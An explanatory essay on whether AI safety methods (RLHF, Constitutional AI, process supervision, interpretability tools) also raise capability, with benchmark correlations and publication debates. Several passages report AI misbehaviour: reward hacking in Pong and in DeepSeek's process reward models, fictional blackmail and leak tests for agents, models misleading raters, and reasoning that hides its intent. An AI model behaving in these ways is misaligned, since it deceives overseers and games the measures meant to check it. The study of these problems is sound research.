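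How closely a calibration score follows capability can depend on the formula. When a well-calibrated model is 70 per cent confident, it is right 70 per cent of the time. The Brier score, a common measure, adds a penalty for uncertainty to the calibration error, and lower is better. A model that is always 60 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 90 per cent confident and right 90 per cent of the time, but in a simple yes-or-no version their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09. Across chat models, performance on the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for calibration error alone.

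This makes safety-washing easy, whether or not a company intends it. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting one part of BBQ, a test of social bias, as a safety measure. BBQ includes that part as an ordinary question-answering comparison, and scores on that part had a 0.77 correlation with capability.

### Whether the pattern holds for newer models

The strongest chat models in the 2024 study, such as Llama-3 70B, are far behind today's, but capability scores still reduce well to one number. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a single component explains 79 per cent of the variation in a set of frontier models' scores. Safety scores do not reduce well to one number. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which covers eight safety tests on 134 models, one underlying factor explains only 47 per cent of the variation, while three together explain 77 per cent.

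The broadest follow-up, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), partly confirms the original result. It ran 53 models on 56 tests, 48 of which were usable. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability scores than with one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation was strongly negative, so more capable models did worse. The findings were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

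Desai and colleagues also found that tests that use another language model as the judge resembled each other more than tests of the same property did. Some of the apparent link between safety and capability may therefore come from how researchers grade the answers.

Small samples are another problem. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested models on agent tasks, in which a model uses tools and takes actions. The correlation between two of its safety scores was −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but 0.02 across 18. With Ren and colleagues' 26 chat models, a correlation of 0.8 is worth taking seriously, but one of 0.3 could easily be chance.

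In the same study, a score based on two knowledge tests had a correlation of 0.60 with success at ordinary tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. When Wang and colleagues extended the two safety comparisons to about 40 models, the correlation changed to −0.16 for blackmail and leaks and 0.34 for jailbreaks, so the link between knowledge and safe behaviour is evidently unstable.

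Safety scores are harder to interpret for agents, because a weak agent can avoid doing harm by failing at the task. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) separates safe choices from such failures for eight phone-using agents. General ability had a correlation of 0.91 with producing a relevant action, but only 0.24 with whether that action was safe. Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 were almost equal on ordinary phone tasks, at 53.0 and 52.8 per cent, but Claude chose safely 88.0 per cent of the time and MobileAgent 31.4 per cent. In *SABER* (2026), a test of coding agents, DeepSeek-V3.2 failed for lack of ability less often than DeepSeek-V3 (13.8 against 26.1 per cent) but did harm more often (79.6 against 72.4 per cent).

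Other benchmarks provide contrary evidence. *LPS-Bench* (2026) finds that stronger computer-using agents are generally safer, especially proprietary ones, though it suggests that safety training is part of the reason. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) uses "capability-twin" tasks to check whether a coding agent can do the work before judging how it handles the risk. Similarly competent models still differed markedly in safety.

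*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models handle human rights in people's everyday lives, includes the more recent GPT-6.1-sol. That model had the highest capability score by a wide margin, but its safety score was barely above that of Kimi K2.6, whose capability score was 1.06 points lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but slightly lower on safety.

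The pattern therefore remains mixed, as it was in 2024, although the individual correlations from that year are unlikely to hold for current models. Most of the recent evidence on agents suggests that capability poorly predicts whether a model will choose the safe action.

### Why a correlation does not measure spillover

These studies mostly test whether more capable models are safer. Someone deciding whether to share a safety technique needs to know whether the technique also makes models more capable, and the answer to that question can be different.

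Safety and capability scores can be highly correlated even when a safety technique adds no capability. This would happen if the technique were so expensive that only the richest companies used it, and those companies also had the most capable models. A technique could also have a large capability spillover without affecting the correlation. If every company already used it and it had raised every model's capability by the same amount, the ranking of models would be unchanged.

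adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, presented the study on an online forum, where a commenter raised a similar problem. Newer models may be safer because developers have put more safety work into them, and not because they are more capable. The commenter added that anyone could lower a test's correlation by choosing different models, and that if developers began removing weapons knowledge from their best models, the negative correlation for weapons tests could turn positive. adamk, a co-author of the study, agreed that the correlations do not establish a causal connection and depend on which models and capability tests the researchers choose.

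The correlations are more useful for deciding which problems need separate safety work. If a safety property really improves with capability, capability progress will probably deliver much of it anyway, so withholding a technique for it does less lasting damage. If the property stays flat or gets worse as capability rises, other developers are less likely to get the protection without the technique.

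### Testing one technique on a fixed model

A direct test of spillover would apply the technique to one model and measure its safety and capability scores before and after. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) recommended the essential part of this test in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, two years before the *Safetywashing* study. They advised researchers to measure how much a method improves its safety goal, then its effect on general capability.

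A careful test also needs a comparison model, because any extra training may change the scores. For example, researchers could make two copies of a model and give both the same amount of extra training, but use the safety technique on only one.

| Version of the model | Dangerous requests answered | Coding tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 50% |
| After ordinary extra training | 18% | 53% |
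| After extra training with the technique | 8% | 57% |

Coding ability rose by 7 points, but the comparison model shows that 3 of those points came from the extra training. The technique itself added an estimated 4 points, which is its capability spillover, and reduced dangerous answers by 10 points. A rival that already has a similar technique would gain less, and a weaker developer might gain more, so the researchers should repeat the test on several models.

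Blomquist and colleagues asked how an auditor could tell real safety work from safety-washing, and this test is a partial answer. An auditor could run it confidentially and publish the two effects without revealing the method.

Even when the model is held constant, a technique might raise its safety score by making it more capable, so reporting only the safety score is not enough. Ren and colleagues also doubt that researchers will consistently control for capability. Early research on how well image classifiers handle corrupted pictures proposed measures that controlled for general ability, but later work gradually stopped using them. Ren and colleagues prefer safety tests that exclude capability by design, such as calibration error. These tests would make safety claims more trustworthy, but they would not measure how much capability a technique adds.

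Even a well-run capability test can miss part of what an owner would lose by sharing a safety technique. A model that makes fewer embarrassing mistakes may win customers without scoring higher in mathematics or coding. A technique can therefore be worth keeping secret even if it has no measurable capability spillover. An owner would also want to know whether customers prefer the safer version, and by how much.

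### Whether safety research should avoid adding capability

Hendrycks and Mazeika ask safety researchers to improve the balance between safety and capability, and suggest that more cautious researchers avoid "capabilities externalities" (capability gained as a side effect) almost entirely. They reason that greater intelligence can help a model avoid accidents but also make it more dangerous, so a method that raises both safety and capability scores may not reduce total risk.

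Their example of a good target is anomaly detection, or noticing when an input is unlike anything in the training data. More accurate image classifiers are generally better at it, so a researcher could make apparent progress just by building a more accurate one. But some methods improve detection well beyond what the classifier's accuracy would predict.

Some researchers object that they must advance capability to study the dangers of more advanced systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many safety problems can be studied without doing so, and that other people will raise capability anyway. Another objection is that a well-intentioned group should race ahead of everyone else. They reply that such a group probably couldn't keep a large lead, and that the resources might do more good in safety research.

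A harder objection is that developers may only adopt safety techniques that also improve their products. Such techniques will spread without much persuasion, even in a close race. Hendrycks and Mazeika accept part of this, since they advise researchers to limit how much safety features hurt performance so that developers are more likely to include them. But their stricter standard would still discourage techniques that go further and improve performance.

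adamk and colleagues go further in one respect. Their ideal is a training method that makes as many safety properties as possible improve along with capability. A developer who cared only about performance would then get safer models as well. If the method became standard, it could protect people even from the least careful developers, who are the main concern in the weakest-link pattern.

The strict standard can also rule out a method worth sharing. If one method cuts dangerous answers by 1 per cent and adds no capability, and another halves them but slightly improves coding, the standard would select the first. Sharing the second could still reduce total risk, as in the earlier example of two developers, unless the closer race made them careless. Improving the balance between safety and capability is a better general aim than avoiding all spillover, but someone has to measure both effects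 and judge what a closer race would do.

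## Training on feedback: safety methods that also built better products

Between 2017 and 2023, researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic published three training methods that were meant to improve safety and also seemed likely to improve products. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's comparisons of its outputs. Constitutional AI replaces some of those people with a model that applies written principles. Process supervision gives feedback on each step of a model's reasoning instead of only on the final answer. Competitors, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, later adopted or tried versions of all three.

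### Learning a goal from comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and learns which actions earn more. Someone has to write the rule that calculates the reward, which is hard for a task like scrambling an egg. If the rule describes the task poorly, the program can earn a high reward by doing something nobody wanted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) connected this problem to wider concerns about AI systems whose objectives differ from human values, and proposed letting people's judgments define the task.

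Their method runs three processes side by side:

1. The program acts, and a standard learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more predicted reward.
2. A person watches pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip.
3. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices. Its scores are the predicted reward in the first process.

If the reward model gives clips A and B the scores *R*(A) and *R*(B), it predicts that the person will prefer A with probability

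*e*^*R*(A) / (*e*^*R*(A) + *e*^*R*(B)).

If the reward model gives two clips equal scores, each has a 50 per cent chance of being picked. A clip that leads by 1 point has a 73 per cent chance, and one that leads by 2 points has an 88 per cent chance. When the person picks a clip that the model had given a low chance, training changes the scores a lot. The reward model can then score behaviour that nobody has watched, which makes the method practical. People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the program's interactions with its environment.

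A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, without anyone writing a rule for a backflip. On a set of standard robotics tasks, 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as the true reward. Atari games were harder and needed about 5,500. Christiano and colleagues estimated that this many comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and that the computing would cost about $25.

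One experiment with computer-generated comparisons instead of human ones showed a weakness that still affects these methods. When all the feedback came at the start of training, the program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so its rallies went on forever. The reward model had learned only part of the goal, and the program exploited the gap, which researchers call reward hacking.

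### From simulated robots to a commercial assistant

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied RLHF to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of a web page, which is different from doing what a user asks. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked the model's answers, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scored highly. OpenAI called the result InstructGPT.

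The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (weights) to answers from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time. When a task required the model to rely only on a text it had been given, InstructGPT invented information in 21 per cent of cases and GPT-3 in 41 per cent. Training the largest InstructGPT took less than 2 per cent of the computing power used to train GPT-3. For OpenAI's customers, RLHF was therefore worth more than making the model over 100 times larger, and a competitor probably had more to gain from it than from most other safety techniques.

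InstructGPT initially did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation, a loss that researchers call an alignment tax. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text back into the training recovered much of the loss. An auditor who used only those tests to measure capability spillover might have concluded that RLHF had none, even though customers were getting a far better product.

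The safety gains were smaller. InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but it was no less biased on two standard tests. When prompted to be as biased as possible, it was more toxic than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Ouyang and colleagues had not trained it to refuse harmful requests, and they acknowledged that a model that follows instructions better is easier to misuse.

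A competitor that learns RLHF therefore gets a way to train a model toward the behavior its labels favor. In later experiments at Anthropic, a model trained only on labels for helpfulness became more harmful as training went on, while one trained on labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness became less harmful.

### Written principles in place of human labels

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which reports those Anthropic experiments, set out to fix two problems with RLHF. Anthropic's earlier assistant often dodged sensitive questions because the people labelling its answers had rewarded evasion. RLHF also needed tens of thousands of human labels. Companies often keep these labels private, and nobody could summarise them even if they were public. Bai and colleagues replaced the human labels for harmlessness with a "constitution" of short written principles, 16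 for each stage of training.

The first stage starts with a model trained only to be helpful. Asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommends an app. The researchers then prompt the model to identify what is harmful in its answer, and it responds that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy. Prompted to rewrite the answer, it advises against the idea. The model goes through this cycle four times, with a randomly chosen principle each time. The researchers then train a fresh model on the revised answers, together with ordinary helpful ones.

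In the second stage, the new model writes two answers to each prompt. Another model compares them using a principle, such as choosing what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to say. If it gives the first answer a 70 per cent chance of being better, that probability becomes the label. Bai and colleagues collected 182,831 of these comparisons for harmlessness and combined them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. Training then proceeds as in RLHF.

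Human raters judged the constitutional models less harmful than equally helpful RLHF models, and the constitutional models almost never gave evasive answers. Part of this advantage probably came from a change in the instructions. These raters were told to prefer thoughtful refusals to evasive ones, but the RLHF models were trained on labels collected when evasion was acceptable. Too much training also made the constitutional models preachy and led them to add stock reassurances to their answers.

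Constitutional AI both depends on capability and adds to it. It needs a capable model as the judge, and Bai and colleagues found that models got much better at recognising harm as their general ability improved. It also makes training cheaper and more flexible, because a developer can change a model's tone or personality by rewriting a few sentences. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), models trained with this and similar methods also do better on some reasoning tasks and make up fewer facts. *Constitutional AI* warns that the method also makes it easier to train harmful systems and to release systems that people have not observed closely.

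Outsiders can reproduce the method without a large company's resources. *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025), from Stanford, repeated the whole procedure on a small open-weight model, Llama 3-8B, using a simpler training algorithm that needs no separate reward model.

### Feedback on every step

A model can reach the right answer to a maths problem through bad reasoning. Outcome supervision, which checks only the final answer, rewards the model anyway. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) tested an alternative at OpenAI called process supervision. People marked each step of a model's solutions as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, usually stopping at the first mistake. A process reward model learned to predict these marks.

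The process reward model scores a whole solution by multiplying together its estimated probability that each step is correct. A solution whose three steps score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.98 gets 0.84. One whose steps score 0.99, 0.97 and 0.20 gets 0.19, and it probably went wrong at the third step.

The researchers had a model write many solutions to each problem, used a reward model to choose one, and checked that solution's final answer. When the reward model was trained with process supervision, the chosen answer was right for 78.2 per cent of 500 problems from MATH, a demanding mathematics test set. The researchers also used recent exams that could not have been in the model's original training data. The table gives the percentage of problems solved when each method picked from 100 attempts.

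| Exam | Outcome supervision | Process supervision | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 68.9 | 86.7 | 80.0 |
| AP Chemistry | 68.9 | 80.0 | 71.7 |
| AP Physics | 77.8 | 86.7 | 82.2 |
| AMC 10 and 12 (maths competitions) | 49.1 | 53.2 | 32.8 |
| All | 63.8 | 72.9 | 61.3 |

These two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so the comparison was not quite fair. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which only the type of feedback differed, and process supervision still gave clearly better results. An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues had found little difference in final accuracy on primary-school maths. Lightman and colleagues think this was because that study used much less feedback.

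"Let's Verify Step by Step" concludes that process supervision has a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performs better, and expresses the hope that this will encourage developers to adopt it. There is good evidence that it performs better, at least in mathematics, but the case that it is safer rests on argument. People can follow and check step-by-step reasoning more easily, and a model rewarded for steps that people endorse has less reason to find a harmful shortcut to the right result. The experiments did not test whether a model trained this way behaves more safely. They used process supervision only to train the reward models that chose among solutions, not the model that wrote them.

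OpenAI published the step labels as an open dataset, PRM800K, to encourage alignment research. It contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Human labels are expensive, so the release gave other researchers data that few could have paid for themselves.

### How the methods reached competitors

Seven months after PRM800K, *Math-Shepherd* (2023) described how to produce step labels without the expense of human annotators. A model finishes a solution many times from a given step, and the step is labelled according to how often the model reaches the right answer. Reinforcement learning with these labels raised the score of Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, from 28.6 to 33.0 per cent on MATH. Also using the reward model to choose among its answers raised the score to 43.5 per cent. With the same kind of selection, DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model scored 48.1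 per cent.

If OpenAI had described process supervision but kept its labels, it would therefore have had an exclusive resource for only a few months. Keeping the idea secret might have worked for longer, but perhaps not much longer, because Uesato and colleagues had already published on it in 2022.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) improved the reinforcement learning step that all these methods share. It introduced GRPO, an algorithm that needs less memory than the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT. DeepSeek published GRPO and later used it to train its flagship models, and researchers elsewhere now build on it. Openness about RLHF thus gave the wider field, including the companies that had published first, a better algorithm to use.

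DeepSeek also adopted Constitutional AI. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) cites Anthropic's paper and describes using "the constitutional AI approach" for questions whose answers a program cannot check. The model voted several times on its own answers, and the votes served as feedback. On RewardBench, a test of how well models judge answers, voting raised DeepSeek-V3's average from 87.0 to 89.6. The best Claude model in the comparison scored 88.7.

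DeepSeek credits Constitutional AI with a significant improvement in "subjective evaluations", where people or models judge open-ended answers. It does not isolate how much of V3's performance came from the method, or report that the method made V3's answers less harmful. Anthropic developed the method to reduce harm without human labels, but DeepSeek presents it mainly as a general way for models to improve themselves. There is therefore better evidence that the method improved a competitor's product than that it benefited the public.

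OpenAI and Anthropic published these techniques, although the theory of public goods predicts that companies will hide methods this valuable. One explanation is that they shared the methods but not everything needed to match their products. For example, InstructGPT's training prompts came largely from OpenAI's customers, so a competitor would have had to find its own. The PRM800K release was unusual because it included the labels.

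### Why DeepSeek dropped process rewards

DeepSeek had less success with process supervision. Its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, did not use the method but performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek's report on R1 lists process reward models among its failed attempts. DeepSeek found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct. Using a model to make that judgment led to reward hacking, and keeping the reward model up to date complicated the training.

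*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek instead trained an initial version, R1-Zero, using simple programs that checked whether the final answer was right and in the correct format. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and GRPO compared each answer's reward with the group's average. If two of four answers were right, the right ones would score +1 and the wrong ones −1. Every step in a right answer gets credit, including any faulty ones. Even so, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a difficult maths competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training.

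This is more consistent with the OpenAI result than it seems. Lightman and colleagues used their reward model to choose among solutions from a fixed model, so the only mistakes it could overrate were ones that model already made. Reinforcement learning keeps changing the model towards whatever gets a high score, and over thousands of rounds the model can develop new ways to get high scores for bad solutions. *VeriGate* (2026) describes the same problem in process reward models, which help identify which steps deserve credit but have flaws that models learn to exploit when trained directly on their scores. *Math-Shepherd* did get gains from reinforcement learning, so the method can work on a smaller scale.

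R1 also supports part of OpenAI's safety argument. R1-Zero was rewarded only for outcomes, and its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek added a reward for sticking to one language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance, an example of an alignment tax.

Spillover affects the economics of sharing safety methods, but R1 shows that it is hard to predict. In 2023, process supervision seemed to have a large commercial benefit. Less than two years later, DeepSeek matched one of OpenAI's best reasoning models with R1, after trying process supervision and abandoning it.

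### What the methods do in 2025 and 2026

Preference feedback still shapes how models talk to users and what they refuse, but much of their training in reasoning now relies on automatic checks. R1's last round of reinforcement learning had 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the final 400 because longer use risked reward hacking. One reward model scored helpfulness, and another, trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, scored safety. DeepSeek-V3, rather than people, made the comparisons used to train the helpfulness model. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, treats judging by a language model as a standard alternative to human feedback, and Constitutional AI as one version of it.

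Process supervision has spread beyond mathematics. *BioPRM* (2026) uses it to find errors in the steps of biology lab protocols, and cites similar work in medicine and other sciences. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes extending it to agents, where it is often unclear whether a single action was right until the task is over. Other researchers now train step-checkers with formal verification software instead of human labels.

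Researchers are also trying to fix the problems DeepSeek met. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that process reward models often fail on maths problems harder than those in the two standard training sets. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model only for correctly judging whether a whole solution is right, and finds that the model also gets better at checking individual steps. In *GRPO-VPS* (2026), a form of process supervision based on verifiable checks raised a Qwen maths model's average score by 27.7 points, compared with 23.2 for another process-based method. Most of this work aims to improve performance, and its value for safety also depends on whether rewarding a model's written reasoning teaches it to hide what it is doing.

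### Whether RLHF did more harm than good

Some AI safety researchers think their field should never have developed RLHF. They argue that it made language models profitable, drew investment into AI and so brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano (2023) defended the work that began with the 2017 paper in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*.

Christiano's main argument is that researchers have to solve the simple problems before they can study the hard ones. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also depend on training a model from expensive human judgments. Before 2017, many researchers thought such training would never be practical. RLHF also gives researchers realistic examples of its own failures to study, such as a model that learns to mislead the people rating it.

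On the harm, Christiano argued that RLHF mattered less to companies' profits than critics assumed, since training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. He also argued that others would have developed RLHF once it became commercially important. In his view, holding back would have left people underestimating what AI could do, and progress would have been more abrupt when they found out. He estimated that his own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI closer by a few days, though he called this a wild guess.

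The main critic in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* pointed to ChatGPT, which had reached an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch. The critic saw RLHF as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion in extra investment would have. Christiano credited ChatGPT's success to its chat format, easy access and a better underlying model, and thought that training on good example conversations would have had a similar effect.

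Neither side had a controlled experiment. The closest comparison was between two OpenAI models: text-davinci-002, which was trained to imitate answers that people rated highly, and text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF. Christiano thought the difference between them was real but modest. Other commenters noted that the models might also differ in their training data. A test on two copies of the same model would have settled how much RLHF added.

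Christiano and his critic were closer in their numerical estimates than their rhetoric had suggested. Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have increased total AI investment by 2 to 5 per cent, and estimated that its release had brought artificial general intelligence forward by one to four weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks. These are guesses about the effect of ChatGPT as a whole, and RLHF was only part of the product.

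They also disagreed about how soon somebody else would have built RLHF. The critic observed that Anthropic, whose staff came largely from OpenAI, was the only other capability-focused laboratory to set up its own version between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT. But the 2017 paper cites work from 2011 and 2012 on learning from human rankings and follows the same basic approach as some of it. The idea was already available, and Christiano and colleagues added evidence that it worked on complex tasks at a reasonable cost. Without their work, RLHF could plausibly have arrived a few years later, but a delay of decades is unlikely.

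Another commenter argued that if others would have built RLHF anyway, the safety researchers' work made no difference, and that otherwise it did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano replied that doing something sooner has effects of its own, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits.

A simple calculation supports this reply. Suppose the work brought RLHF forward by *T* months, and each of those months gave safety research a benefit *b* but did harm *c* by speeding up AI. The net effect is *T* × (*b* − *c*). With *b* = 3 and *c* = 2, the net effect is 6 for a six-month head start and 24 for a two-year one. With *c* = 4, the results are −6 and −24. A longer head start makes the net effect larger, but whether it is good or bad depends on whether *b* is larger than *c*.

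Christiano conceded that most of the methods meant to follow RLHF did not work well on models as weak as GPT-3. He had expected debate and similar methods to become interesting with models about a hundred times smaller than the ones they turned out to need. Safety researchers therefore could not make full use of their early start, which lowers *b*.

The critics' argument is mainly against developing RLHF and using it in products, and less against publishing it. The investment they worry about followed the release of a popular chatbot. If OpenAI had used RLHF without publishing it, the chatbot would have attracted much the same attention, and competitors would have hurried to build their own chatbots while knowing less about how to make them refuse dangerous requests. Publication did help competitors catch up, which may have intensified the race, but they could already see that the product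 worked and had strong reasons to find out how.

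## Interpretability tools: published, withheld or sold

RLHF, Constitutional AI and process supervision evaluate a model by what it writes. Interpretability researchers try to find which calculations inside the model produced the writing. They might catch a model that gives good answers for bad reasons, but they might also learn how to build a better model. Anthropic and Google have nevertheless published major interpretability tools, and there is much less evidence of capability spillover from them than from RLHF. This may be changing, because some researchers now use the tools to train models, and investors have put $200 million into one company that sells the technology.

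### From activations to a traced answer

A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through many layers of artificial neurons, whose outputs are called activations. Anyone with the model's weights can read every activation, but this explains little because a single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many neurons.

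A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that tries to separate the concepts again. It describes the activations as a combination of "features" and then rebuilds the activations from that description. Training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × sparsity penalty.

The penalty grows as more features become active, and λ sets its weight. Suppose a model had only two neurons and the autoencoder had three features: "Texas" stands for activity in the first neuron, "music" for activity in the second, and "anger" for equal activity in both. If both neurons are equally active, "Texas" plus "music" would rebuild the activations perfectly, but so would "anger" alone. The penalty is smaller for "anger" because it is a single feature. Researchers name each feature by reading the text that activates it.

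A list of features doesn't show how the model gets from a question to an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method for connecting the features. The method uses a transcoder, a relative of the autoencoder, to predict a block of neurons' output from its input, so that the transcoder's features can stand in for the neurons. The connections are calculated in a way that closely follows earlier published work by Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, two of whom were at universities.

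Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, with 30 million features. In one example, they had the model complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It correctly answered Austin. They traced the answer like this:

1. They recorded which features were active. These included features for Dallas, for capitals and for Texas, which the prompt did not mention.
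2. They calculated how much each feature contributed to later ones, by multiplying its activation by the strength of the connection. To use invented numbers, a "Texas" feature with an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.6 would contribute 1.2 to a "say Austin" feature. A "say a capital" feature might add 0.5, for a total of 1.7.
3. They removed the features and connections that had little effect. This typically cuts the number of features and other elements to a tenth and loses about 20 per cent of the explanation.
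4. They grouped similar features and read off the main path, from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas and "capital" to Austin.
5. They tested the path on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, Claude answered Sacramento.

The last step is essential because the trace describes a substitute for the model. In a test on a smaller model, the best substitute chose the same next word as the original only half the time. To study a single prompt, the researchers add corrections that make the substitute match the model exactly, but they can't interpret them. The method also doesn't explain why the model moves information from one word to another. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

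### What Anthropic and Google released

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free code for making these traces, two months after the research papers. Users can also make traces in a web browser on Neuronpedia, a site for interpretability research. Anthropic demonstrated the code on two small open-weight models, Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.2. Tracing requires access to a model's activations, so outsiders could check the method on open-weight models but not use it to inspect Claude.

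The Gemma traces relied on transcoders from Gemma Scope, an earlier Google release. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) announced a larger set for the newer Gemma 3 models. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues' *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) describes autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Anyone can download these tools. Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over 1 trillion parameters to make them, according to Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*. Few universities could do that, so the release resembles OpenAI's publication of its expensive step labels.

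Other groups quickly extended the tools. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) describes a joint project by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Decode Research (which runs Neuronpedia), the company Goodfire and the research group EleutherAI. Four teams divided the work of training and comparing 11 types of transcoder, and EleutherAI wrote training code for people with little computing power. Users could repeat the Dallas experiment in their browsers. The tools also gained support for Qwen3 4B, a Chinese model, and Neuronpedia later reported support for transcoders trained at Meta. Anthropic thus got improvements to its method from its competitors Google and Meta.

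It also got criticism. *Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* describes a one-week project that tested Anthropic's type of transcoder on a toy model whose workings the researchers already knew. The transcoder could turn a calculation with several steps into a sum of single steps, which gave the right output but the wrong explanation. The sparsity penalty can encourage this, and there was preliminary evidence of a similar problem in real language models. Such an error could make a trace like the Dallas one misleading, and a company that kept the method private might have relied on it much longer before noticing the error.

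Sparse autoencoders have been disappointing in other ways. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an overview from September 2026, reports that different teams produced different feature maps of the same model. A feature that seemed to mean "God" could also activate on text unrelated to religion. For practical work such as lie detection, simpler methods generally did as well as the maps or better.

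### The 2023 argument about publishing

Two years before Anthropic released its tools, AI safety researchers were debating whether to publish such work at all. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, considered publication good unless it advanced capability more than alignment. It brings newcomers into the field, helps researchers build careers and exposes their mistakes. Hobbhahn and Chan also described three ways that it could add capability:

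- An attempt to make a model easier to understand might directly make it better. They knew of no case where this had happened.
- A finding might give somebody else an idea for a better design. They knew of two cases.
- Good tools might speed up ordinary development. An engineer who can see whether a model has learned a concept needs less trial and error.

They thought that the more useful interpretability became for safety, the more it would probably add to capability. They also expected a few discoveries to have most of the impact, so a series of harmless publications would be weak evidence that the next one was safe.

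Their advice therefore depended on the type of work. They saw little risk in publishing a detector for a particular concept, and even less in publishing another example of a known mechanism. But a basic insight into how neural networks work could change how everyone builds them, so they would first show it only to a few trusted people.

Researchers have disagreed about whether to publish interpretability research. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, opposed secrecy because the field was important but still not very good, and needed many more people. Nate Soares preferred a large community that shared its research internally, kept it from everyone else and promised not to use it to advance capability. Stephen Casper pointed out that many techniques for making models easier to interpret also make them perform worse, and thought it might be especially important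 to publish those.

### Capability gains from looking inside

The best-known case of spillover began with Anthropic's work on induction heads, parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns. If a text has mentioned Ada Lovelace, induction heads make "Lovelace" more likely after the next "Ada". This work influenced the design of H3 ("Hungry Hungry Hippos"). H3 replaces most of a model's attention, the part that moves information between words, with a component that needs less computation. Its designers used pattern-copying tasks to find out what earlier alternatives to attention lacked.

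*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* concludes that H3 and a related paper would probably not bring powerful AI much closer, because such designs seemed unlikely to become the best available. The example still made the author more worried about publishing. Chan confirmed in a comment on the case study that H3 had helped prompt the 2023 post, but thought H3 shouldn't change anyone's views much. The citations show that interpretability influenced the design, but not how much worse the design would have been without it.

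The capability gains are larger under a broader definition of interpretability. Potts argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that sustained study of attention has led to "numerous fundamental improvements" in models. Some of that study was informal, unlike the structured methods that interpretability researchers usually publish, so keeping those methods secret might not have prevented it.

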